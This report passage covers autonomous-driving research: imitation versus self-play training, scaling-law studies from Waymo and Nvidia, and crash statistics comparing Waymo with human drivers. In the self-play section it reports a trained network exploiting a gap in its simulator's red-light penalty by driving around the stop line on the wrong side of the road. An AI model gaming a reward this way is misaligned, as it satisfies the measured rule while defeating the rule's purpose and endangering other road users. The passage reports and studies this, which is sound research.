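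Some of these altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, which was useful because the real recordings contained no collisions. The team added penalties for such events to the loss. The collision penalty, for instance, was

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

where B is the predicted probability that the car will occupy a point, Obj is 1 if another object is there and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all W × H points of the picture. The penalty is zero if the car's predicted position overlaps with nothing. Finally, the team switched off the imitation part of the loss for a random half of the examples, so that in those cases the network learned only from the penalties and related predictions about the scene.

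In a simulated test of recovery on a curve, pure imitation failed in all 20 variants. Adding synthetic mistakes raised the success rate to half, and the final version succeeded every time. When a parked car was in the way, the final version hit it in 10 percent of the variants, while every other version, including the one trained with both synthetic mistakes and penalties, hit it about half the time. Behind a slow car, a version that simply gave imitation half its usual weight did better than the final one. With only 20 variants per test, the exact rates mean little, but a change from no recoveries to 20 is clearly not chance.

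All versions used the same real driving, so this improvement came from better methods and synthetic data. The experiment leaves open whether imitation would have succeeded with much more data. The sixty days of driving came to about 1,440 hours, and the internal dataset that Waymo's researchers used in 2025 was about 310 times larger. The experiment's researchers acknowledged that the final network was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

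The results also show that a forecaster who saw only the open-loop scores would have preferred the wrong system. Open-loop tests compare a predicted path with a recorded one without letting the network drive, and pure imitation had smaller errors on them than the final version. It did much worse in closed-loop tests, where the network's own driving determines what it meets next.

### End-to-end training at Tesla and Waymo

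ChauffeurNet still depended on a format that people had designed. Understanding AI reports that Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design, although the old code had been easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the difficulty was putting human values into code. A programmer would have to specify, for example, how much passenger discomfort is acceptable to give a cyclist more room. A trained model can learn such trade-offs from examples of how people drive.

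Waymo presents its design as an alternative to both approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a second, slower one that interprets unusual scenes. The second is a vision-language model, which handles images and text, and Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this model can signal that the car should take another route. A third network uses the output of the first two to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.

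Waymo trains these networks together, passing error signals back through all of them, so the system is end-to-end in how it is trained. According to Understanding AI, Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" refers to a way of training, and that such a system can still have modules. Unlike a pure end-to-end model, Waymo's also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which engineers can check. A separate layer in the car tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based.

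Waymo's large models are too slow to run in a car, so it uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". This gives the car some of the benefit of a big training run without a much bigger onboard computer. In *ML at Waymo* (2026), Paul Tsui, who heads Waymo's machine-learning platform, named training larger models on bigger datasets as one of its key challenges, so the company evidently still expects to gain from scale.

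Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Axios points out that Waymo gains commercially if everyone accepts standards that reward its long head start. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's rivals Tesla and Wayve, a British company, play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a single large model. Wayve's own diagram includes a separate safety component. The companies' designs may well be more alike than their descriptions suggest.

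### What compute and data were needed for

Case histories can establish the order of events, and engineers' accounts of failures can show how an input helped. Neither can show how much the input helped, because any two of the seven systems differ in many ways. The cases are also a biased sample, because projects that failed despite having similar computers and data are less likely to become well known.

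Vehicles could drive themselves before computers were powerful enough to train large networks. ALVINN steered a van after a training run of about 10¹⁰ FLOP, and Boss drove among other cars with hardly any training. The number of finishers in the two desert races also rose too quickly for hardware to explain, from none in March 2004 to five in October 2005. Under Moore's law, chips would have improved by a factor of about 1.7 in those 19 months. The 2005 course was different and may have been easier, and teams could also buy more computers. But two of Stanley's six computers were idle during the race, which suggests that its software had enough computing power.

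Compute still mattered in those years, even though the early cars did without large-scale training. Washington Technology's *Pedal to the metal* (2008) reports that Chris Urmson, who led the Boss team, called better computing power a critical factor. A 1989 workstation can't process data from several lidars and compare many paths in real time.

Boss's failures illustrate what training was later needed for. Although it won, Urmson and colleagues counted three occasions in 85 km when it might have called for human help, or one every 28 km. They wrote that human-level driving would require a much richer description of the scene than rectangles and predicted motions, and that cars might have to understand gestures and eye contact. Programmers could write rules for barrels and dust, but not for everything that appears on roads. A network trained on enough images can recognise many of these things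 without a rule for each. Waymo now uses its vision-language model for some of the problems the Boss team identified, such as interpreting a police officer's hand signals.

Compute also became necessary for testing. The Boss team had a playbook of more than 250 driving situations and drove over 1,500 km in its last three weeks of preparation. The team warned that such tests would probably not be enough for a commercial product, because developers could tune a car to pass them without making it reliable elsewhere. Waymo now cites tens of billions of simulated miles and uses a trained "critic" to find bad driving in simulated and real trips. Much of this computation is used to check whether the driver is good enough to release.

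Simulation has changed as well. Bansal and colleagues could create mistakes easily because their network took simple drawings as input, and they could move a car by moving a box. They expected this to be difficult with raw camera images. Waymo (2026) has since introduced the Waymo World Model, a large trained model that generates synthetic camera and lidar data for situations its cars have not encountered, without needing a simplified, hand-designed picture of the road.

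So compute and data seem to have mattered most in turning a demonstration into a dependable service. This explanation fits the engineers' own accounts, but it is weaker because other things also improved over the same period.

### Other causes

Lidar made perception much easier because it measures distance directly, whereas a program has to infer distance from a camera image. The Boss team relied mostly on lidar and radar because it thought direct measurements of distance and speed would be more useful than richer images that were harder to interpret. A better sensor thus replaced some computation. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo still combines cameras, lidar and radar, and Thirumalai told Axios that its models had much better visibility with all three than with any one removed.

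Detailed maps help in a similar way, because much of the work of understanding a road takes place before the trip. The Boss team traced the roads by hand from aerial images, and the car used painted lane markings to correct its position on the map. During the race, the correction exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes and peaked at 2.5 metres. The team thought that without it, Boss would probably have spent a significant amount of time off the road or in the wrong lane. Waymo treats its map as one more input, and says the map frees the onboard computer to process whatever is new or moving.

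Remote assistance reduces what a car must be able to do on its own. Urmson and colleagues estimated that human help on those three occasions would have saved about 15 minutes of a race that took just over four hours, and would have made much of their complicated recovery software unnecessary. Waymo's cars can likewise request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. A service can therefore open before its software can handle everything, as long as the car can detect when it needs help and wait safely for an answer.

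A company can also choose where to operate. Waymo began in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain, and was in eleven cities by May 2026, according to Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), a podcast interview with its co-chief executive. So the date of the first driverless service depended partly on how easy a place Waymo chose to start in. Developing a car that could drive anywhere would have taken longer with the same compute and data.

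All of this required long-term funding. Sebastian Thrun of the Stanley team founded Google's project in 2009, and Urmson was among its early leaders. The project took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public, longer than many investors would have waited. Long-term funding also kept experienced people together, and their knowledge doesn't appear in any record of compute or data.

Tesla's history suggests that a large fleet is not enough to produce a driverless car. By 2016 its customers had driven far more miles than Waymo's test cars, yet Waymo opened a driverless service in 2020, while Tesla's 2024 software still needed a person to supervise it. The comparison is imperfect, because mileage overstates how much training data Tesla had, and because Tesla had set itself a harder task, with cheaper sensors and no fixed service area.

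## Experiments with driving models: more data, more compute, more simulation

Researchers measure how much a driving model gains from scale by training the same design many times with different amounts of data, parameters or compute. If the errors fall along a smooth curve, they fit a formula called a scaling law and use it to predict the result of a bigger training run. In 2025, teams at Waymo and Nvidia published large studies of this kind. Both found that a model's predictions of human driving improve steadily with scale, but the teams disagreed about whether the model also drives better.

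### Waymo: predicting what road users do next

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained transformers to predict how eight road users at a time would move. A model receives five seconds of past motion, the map and the traffic lights, and predicts the next 11 seconds in half-second steps. At each step it assigns a probability to every movement on a fixed list, much as a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the movement that actually occurred, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. A person was driving the Waymo car in all 447,000 hours of recordings.

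The loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training examples D roughly as follows:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are positive constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more examples. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited data and compute, because a driver approaching a junction may turn either way and there may be nothing in the scene to show which.

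Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a bigger model sees fewer examples. The team trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters on seven budgets. On each budget, the smallest models did badly because they had too little capacity, and the largest did badly because they saw too few examples. The team fitted a curve to find the best size in between, then measured how this size grew with the compute C:

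best N ∝ C^0.63, best D ∝ C^0.44

Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times larger (10^0.63) and about 2.8 times as many examples (10^0.44). These factors multiply to about 12 instead of 10, but the difference is within the exponents' error margins of 0.08 and 0.06. A thousand times the compute would call for about 21 times as many examples, so a company that only buys more chips will eventually run short of driving data.

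For the same training compute, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge than language, and that a model needs many recordings to learn rare manoeuvres because most driving is uneventful. A small model suits a car, whose computer has to run it many times a second.

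On a plot with logarithmic axes, a pure power law would be a straight line. The best loss on each budget instead followed a curve that flattened towards the right, and the team got a much better fit by adding a constant:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞, with b negative

It is unclear what the constant L∞ measures. It could be the real unpredictability of traffic, which no amount of compute would reduce. But the team's leading explanations are the limited dataset, the heavy overlap between neighbouring examples, and the few facts the model receives about each road user. Engineers could improve all of these, so it would be a mistake to treat a constant fitted to this one experiment as a limit on driving in general.

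Baniodeh and colleagues also varied run-time compute by having trained models generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures, which they grouped into six. Generating more futures made a small model competitive with a larger one up to a point, beyond which the larger model used compute more efficiently. Jones found a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex.

Another experiment examined whether a model can learn to drive by observing other people's cars. The team removed the Waymo car's own path from the training data and then tested how well the models predicted it. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful as two to three miles of recordings that included the car's own path. This would make ordinary traffic a large additional source of data, but all the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so the result may not hold for footage from other cars or roadside cameras.

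### How Waymo counted closed-loop failures

Predicting a path is an open-loop task, so to test the models in closed loop, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained each one further to follow a route. They then let it drive for 30 seconds at a time in simulated traffic, where some road users repeated recorded movements and others reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The software chose one close to the average of the others, with a small bonus for progress, and the car followed the first tenth of a second of that path.

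A scenario counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The team adjusted the progress bonus so that all models were about equally assertive, because a less assertive model might have seemed safer just because it moved less.

The number of failures fell as training compute grew, roughly as a power law plus a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop results can be a good guide to closed-loop driving, at least when models differ only in scale. They caution that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a law for closed-loop failures. The additional round of training took 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest main training run, so the main runs ranged from about 10¹⁸ to somewhat more than 10²⁰ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took roughly a million times as much compute as the largest of these runs.

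The failure count is also hard to translate into safety. A model that waits much longer than the human driver fails the scenario even if waiting was safe, so the count can fall without the model avoiding any more collisions. The failure rate also can't be converted into failures per mile of ordinary driving, because the scenarios came from a set chosen to be interesting and varied.

### Nvidia: from camera images to a path

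Naumann and colleagues at Nvidia studied an end-to-end driving model that, in its basic version, receives one image from a front camera, the car's current speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn left in 40 metres". It outputs the car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers trained it on ten datasets, starting with 16 hours of driving and doubling each time up to 8,192 hours, and kept the training and test roads in separate areas. Their main measure was the distance between the end of the predicted path and where the human driver actually went. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced this distance from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by 2.6 percent.

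If the error with 16 hours of data counts as 1, the fitted formula is:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

With 8,192 hours, the second term is 0.038 and the total is 0.581. More data can only reduce the 0.038, which is 6.6 percent of the remaining error. Cutting the total by 1 percent means removing 0.0058, or about 15 percent of what data can still remove. This takes (1/0.85)^(1/0.396), or about 1.5, times as many hours. The same calculation for larger improvements gives:

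| Reduction in total error | Share of the 0.038 to remove | Extra hours from the rounded formula | Extra hours that Naumann and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| 3% | 46% | 30,000 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 76% | 289,000 | 273,000 |
| over 6.6% | all | no amount is enough | – |

The small differences between the last two columns presumably come from rounding in the published parameters.

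Nearly all of this extra data is needed because of the constant 0.543. With the same exponent and no constant, a 5 percent improvement would take only about 14 percent more data, or 1,100 hours. So a forecast of how much data a company needs depends mainly on the constant, which is hard to estimate from small datasets. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the formula to the five smallest datasets (up to 256 hours), they got a constant of zero. That fit predicts an error of about 0.69 metres at 8,192 hours, well below the actual 0.91. Adding the next dataset raised the estimated constant to 0.79 metres.

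Even over a short range, most of the forecasts were too optimistic. Using datasets of up to 2,048 hours, the researchers predicted how much data the network would need to reach the errors they later observed. The formula gave 2,593 hours for a result that took 4,096, and 4,793 for one that took 8,192. For turns, a variant of the formula gave 2,789 hours instead of 8,192. The prediction for lane changes was too high, at 10,000 hours instead of 8,192. The estimate of 273,000 hours extends the curve much further than any of these tests, so it shows little more than that this network needed more and more data for each further gain.

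Naumann and colleagues replaced the part of their model that analyses images with a larger one, increasing the whole model from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters. The larger model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's performance with 8,192, or 63 percent less. The small network therefore probably caused some of the apparent limit on data. The training schedule may also have contributed. The researchers went through the smallest dataset 20 times and the largest only twice, so while data grew 512-fold, training compute grew only about 51-fold.

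Lane keeping made up 92 percent of the data in this study, so the average error hides changes in the maneuvers that matter most. With 512 hours of data, adding two side cameras barely changed the overall error but improved predictions for turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 percent.

### Why the closed-loop results disagree

Naumann and colleagues then tested their models in a photorealistic simulator, on two stretches of highway with little traffic. They measured the mean distance between failures, counting a failure whenever the car left the drivable area. The distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, which a car covers in 36 seconds at 100 km/h. The open-loop error, however, kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Altering the training images to resemble the simulator's did not help, nor did enlarging the planning part of the network.

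| | Waymo | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Positions of road users, map, traffic lights | Camera images |
| What the team increased | Model, data and compute together | Mainly data |
| Test | Many varied 30-second scenarios | Two highway scenarios |
| Failure | Collision, or much more or less progress than the human driver | Leaving the drivable area |
| Result | Failures kept falling with compute | No gain after 256 hours |

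The studies may be consistent with each other. At the average speed in Waymo's recordings, about 12.5 mph, a car covers only about 170 metres in 30 seconds, so a model that drifted off the road once per kilometre would stay on it in most scenarios. Waymo's test therefore mostly measures how a model deals with other road users over a short distance, while Nvidia's measures whether it can stay on the road for a long time.

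Nvidia's images could also explain part of the difference. Nvidia trained its models on real photographs and tested them on computer-generated ones, whereas Waymo's models received the same kind of positions in training and in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues say open-loop results transferred poorly to closed-loop results in earlier studies because those studies compared different designs. That explanation doesn't fit Nvidia's plateau, which appeared while the design stayed the same and the data grew.

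Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to compounding errors. ChauffeurNet's developers had met this problem in 2018, when a network trained by pure imitation couldn't recover from its own mistakes. A later experiment by Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, reported in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), supports this explanation. They trained and tested driving models on images from the same simple renderer, so differences in appearance couldn't have caused a plateau. Models trained by pure imitation still stopped improving after about 100 million simulated steps, while models that practised driving during training kept improving.

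In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested imitation models that received positions instead of images. The models' performance in closed-loop tests came close to a plateau after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or some 50 hours of driving. Models that learned by trial and reward in a simulator collided much less. The plateau appeared at about 50 hours in this study and 256 in another, but not at all in Waymo's much larger one, so it seems to depend on the model and the test.

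Jeon and colleagues also used linear probing, which involves training simple classifiers on a network's internal activations, to find where the network expected a nearby vehicle to go. With more data, the networks became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they often recognised the relevant vehicle too late to avoid a near-collision. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. This suggests that the models relied partly on surrounding traffic to decide what to do, a shortcut that works in ordinary scenes and would not show up in an average score.

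Other scaling studies support the open-loop trend but don't settle the closed-loop question. Zheng and colleagues collected 4 million driving examples, about 30,000 hours, for an end-to-end model. Baniodeh and colleagues cite that study as finding power-law improvement using both open-loop and closed-loop tests, while Naumann and colleagues cite it as finding an early closed-loop plateau like their own. Both descriptions could be true if performance rose predictably at first and then levelled off. Jeon and colleagues report that the study also found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones, so the number of hours is a poor measure of a dataset's value.

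DriveGPT, a transformer similar to Waymo's, also improved with scale, but its developers examined closed-loop driving only qualitatively. *SimScale* (2025) reports that going from thousands to millions of recordings improves end-to-end models with diminishing gains, and that also training them to predict video makes better use of the data. DriveVLA-W0 is trained this way. A recorded path gives a model only a few numbers to learn from, while the next camera image contains a lot of information about how the scene changes.

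### Self-play in simulated traffic

Self-play deals with compounding errors directly, because the model experiences the consequences of its own driving. It also removes the need to record more human driving, since a developer can generate experience by buying more compute, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this approach could go, using a simulator called Gigaflow that the team built at Apple. Gigaflow ran 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each.

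The simulated world is simple, with eight artificial maps and 136 km of road in total. The simulator stretches, shears and flips the maps for variety. One network with six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, points along the lanes and road edges, and the state of traffic lights, but no camera images. Each road user gets rewards for reaching its goals and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, harsh movements and running red lights.

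The simulator gives these rewards and penalties different weights for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network is given the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to learn to drive among others whose intentions it can't observe.

Training makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely if they turn out worse. A second network estimates the expected outcome in each situation. As the drivers improve, most moments go as expected and contain almost nothing to learn from. The training program therefore discards up to 80 percent of the samples to concentrate compute on the rare moments when a decision made a difference.

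A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. That is about 180 times the distance in Waymo's dataset. The researchers put the cost at less than $5 per million km, which makes the total under $8,000.

Some skills appeared only after long training. In one test, an obstacle forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they could drive forward and avoid collisions, but only those near the open lane got through. After 10 billion, cars in the far lane sometimes got through, and after 100 billion, all the cars merged reliably. A harder test, with three streams of traffic merging without lights, took a trillion steps. Someone who had stopped at 10 billion might have concluded that the method could not teach merging.

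Gigaflow's finished network outperformed the previous best systems on three public benchmarks without having trained on any of them, even though each of those systems was built for a single benchmark. Two of the benchmarks use scenes from recorded human traffic. On one of these, Waymax, the network had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, of which the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the network's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into it or because the scenario began with a collision already under way. Such benchmarks can therefore measure little further progress.

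In a long test among copies of itself, the network drove an average of over 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with US drivers, who average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But for this test they had reduced the random disturbances in the simulator, let the network make decisions more often, and set every driver to put safety first. A real car shares the road with people, who can't be set to put safety first, so the comparison is weak evidence of how safe the network would be in real traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), published in the same month, reports that the best agents from this kind of training drive far less distance per crash than humans do.

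### Learning to drive among copies

The same paper points out that most successes of self-play came in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. A chess program that gets better at beating itself usually gets better at beating others too. Drivers, by contrast, all want to avoid collisions, and many conventions work equally well as long as everyone shares them. Copies of one network can settle on their own conventions and drive well among themselves, but misjudge what people will do. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

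In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks by self-play on a map of Tartu, an Estonian city where they hope to use the result in a real car. In 63 test scenes, one car approached an intersection or roundabout on the main road while another came from a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the network, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The simulated cars had learned to share the junction safely without following the traffic code, and a person on the side road who obeyed the code would not expect the other car to give way.

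The network also exploited a gap in the rules. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the car sometimes drove around it on the wrong side of the road. The researchers examined 110 red-light violations and attributed 16 percent to this behaviour. Most of the rest occurred because the training simulator and the test defined running a red light differently.

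Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach but fell far short of its results. Their two networks scored 30 and 29 on the main routes of the driving simulator CARLA, against 93 for Gigaflow. In Waymax, another simulator, they collided in 4.3 and 2.2 percent of scenarios, against 0.4 percent. The networks had a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and far less practice, so lack of scale is one possible cause. But the map, the rewards and other details also differed, and a larger network made little difference in preliminary experiments. The network that collided less often in Waymax had practised for only 57 simulated years, against 630 for the other. It was a transformer, so the choice of design mattered more here than an elevenfold difference in experience.

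*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested the effect of practice alone by training models for up to 100 billion steps. It compared how often they collided when driving among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. The collision rates still differed after all that practice, so more steps were not enough to make the models good with unfamiliar drivers. The paper credits Gigaflow's randomised rewards with solving much of this problem. If that is right, Gigaflow's success depended on those rewards as well as on its 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

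Researchers have tried several ways to make the simulated drivers more realistic. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow's artificial maps and its use of the same driving physics for every road user. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own physics, rewards and goals. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) instead combine self-play with a small amount of recorded driving. The recordings would then mainly teach the model which conventions people follow, while simulation would supply most of the practice. Sisask and colleagues see a similar role for human data because they have not found a general rule for judging whether a car gave way properly, so they can't simply reward it.

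### From simulated positions to camera images

Gigaflow's network receives descriptions of the scene that are exact apart from some noise and hidden objects, so it still needs a perception system. Training an end-to-end model by self-play is much harder, because the simulator has to draw an image for every car at every step and a large network has to process it. Rowe and colleagues reduced the computation needed to draw the images by showing vehicles and people as plain boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Their simulator, Gigapixel, can run about 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, and it draws images roughly a thousand times faster than a photorealistic simulator at the same resolution.

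Even so, learning from images by trial and reward would have been too slow, so the researchers divided the training into three stages:

1. A small teacher network learns to drive by self-play, using exact positions as in Gigaflow. It practises for 25 billion steps.
2. A larger student network, which receives only the simple images, drives all the vehicles. In every situation it gets into, the teacher demonstrates what it would do from there, and the student learns to copy this. The student trains for 150 million steps.
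3. The researchers freeze the student's planning part and retrain its perception part on pairs of images, each consisting of a real photograph and a simple drawing of the same scene. The perception part learns to give the planner the same information from either.

The second stage uses DAgger, a form of imitation learning that avoids the weakness of imitating recorded drivers. If the student drifts towards the edge of the road, the teacher shows it how to get back. In a test with a smaller network, DAgger reached the same score as direct trial and reward in about 3,000 times fewer steps.

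Rowe and colleagues tested the adapted models in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recordings of real streets. The better of their two models scored 38.5, while the same design trained on human driving scored 35.7. The gap was larger for a simpler version that proposes only one path, which scored 33.2 with self-play training and 20.7 with human driving data. The human-trained model did better in the most extreme scenarios, partly because it drove fast enough to escape from aggressive cars, while the self-play model gave way and often got stuck. In collisions, the human-trained model was moving at 5.3 metres a second on average and the self-play model at 2.0.

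Most of the improvement came from closed-loop practice rather than self-play itself. With the same simulator and adaptation to real images, pure imitation scored 18.6. Letting the student drive a single car and learn from its own mistakes, among vehicles it did not control, raised the score to 30.1. Having it drive every vehicle added another 3.1 points. The additional points still matter, since each simulated scene then supplies training examples from every car in it, but a developer could get most of the benefit without simulating a population of learners.

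The method also still needs recorded data. Gigapixel started its scenes from 335,000 recorded traffic situations, and its pedestrians and cyclists replayed their recorded movements. The third stage needed real photographs with matching descriptions of the scene. When the researchers left out the step that aligned the planner's information from simulated and real images, the score fell from 33.2 to 18.5, about the level of pure imitation. A model can learn to drive well in simulation and still lose nearly all of the benefit because its perception of real images is slightly different.

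Even in the best HUGSIM result, the model completed only about half of its routes on average, far short of what a driverless service needs. A model trained on boxes and strips can't learn about debris, rain or glare, and a teacher that has every vehicle's position may demonstrate manoeuvres that depend on vehicles the student can't see. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also worked only in simulation, and they write that nobody can make claims about such policies on real roads until someone has transferred them there. Sisask and colleagues still consider the collision rate too high for their planned car in Tartu, and they expect to have to retrain the network with hidden objects and sensor errors before it can drive in traffic.

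## Records from public roads: what deployed cars show about reliability

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, enough to measure how often some kinds of crash happen quite precisely. Road records show how reliable the cars became and whether they kept improving as the service grew, but they can't isolate the effect of compute or data.

### Disengagements and crash reports

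Companies that test with a safety driver usually count disengagements, the times the driver takes over, and California requires them to report these every year. The count depends on the driver as well as the software, because a cautious driver takes over in many situations that would have ended harmlessly. Companies also have some freedom to decide which takeovers to count, and can improve their figures by testing on easier streets. Despite these problems, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has used takeovers reported by Tesla owners to estimate a trend. Disengagements can't be used to measure the reliability of cars that no longer have a safety driver.

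Waymo simulated what would have happened if its operators had not taken over, to try to identify which takeovers had prevented collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators and counts both real and simulated collisions. The only collision in which a Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle was simulated.

Crashes are easier to define than disengagements, but crash counts depend heavily on which minor crashes get reported. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found one crash per 42,017 miles in tests between 2014 and 2017, compared with about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. These rates are not directly comparable, because the test cars' operators had to report damage of any amount, while many human drivers never report a minor crash. The most common crash was another driver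 hitting the test car from behind.

Since 2021 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes if the automation was on within the previous 30 seconds. Until June 2025 this included almost any contact. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made these reports comparable with police records. They reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 of them, or 22 percent, to the police.

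Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes in about 50 million miles, but only 64 of the 372 were serious enough that a person might have reported them. That is one per 781,000 miles, about a third of the rate for human drivers in the same areas, who had one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles. Counting all 372 would reverse the conclusion, because one crash per 134,000 miles is almost twice the human rate.

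*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) documents other ways to misread the federal data. When the driver's seat is empty, Waymo lists the driver as "none", while its former rival Cruise listed a remote operator. Searching for driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 by selecting "none" therefore returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because fleet operators collect a car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Tow trucks took away only the automated car in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, although the automated car was often stationary when it was hit.

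The biggest gap in these records is mileage, because companies have to report crashes but not how far they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, so it is the only company in the IIHS study with a crash rate.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The study was independent of Waymo except for the mileage data. Its weakness is that the researchers had to judge which crashes people would report. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest.

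Waymo's Safety Impact page avoids most of this problem by counting only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which are reported more consistently. The comparison covers five metropolitan areas and excludes freeways. The table shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance and how many Waymo had, regardless of fault. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts with an exact Poisson method that treats the human rate as known.

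| Crashes up to June 2026 | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| – vehicles meeting at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| – front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| – single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
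| – pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| – cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| – motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found the same 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. The interval is narrower than before because the paper covered nearly five times as many miles.

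Front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the car in front can do little to avoid many of them. In the two-vehicle collisions of this type that Teoh and colleagues examined, another driver hit a Waymo car 13 times and a Waymo car hit another vehicle twice. Waymo's rate of hitting others was 91 percent below the human rate, and its rate of being hit was 40 percent below, though the uncertainty interval for the second figure just includes no difference.

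Insurance claims are a useful check because a different group of people decides which incidents count. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared third-party liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Claims reflect who was liable as well as who crashed, so they should favour a car that other people tend to hit.

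The injury figures are low partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, since Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved. Crashes with an airbag deployment, which can happen whether or not the car is empty, fell by the same 82 percent.

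### Objections to the human benchmark

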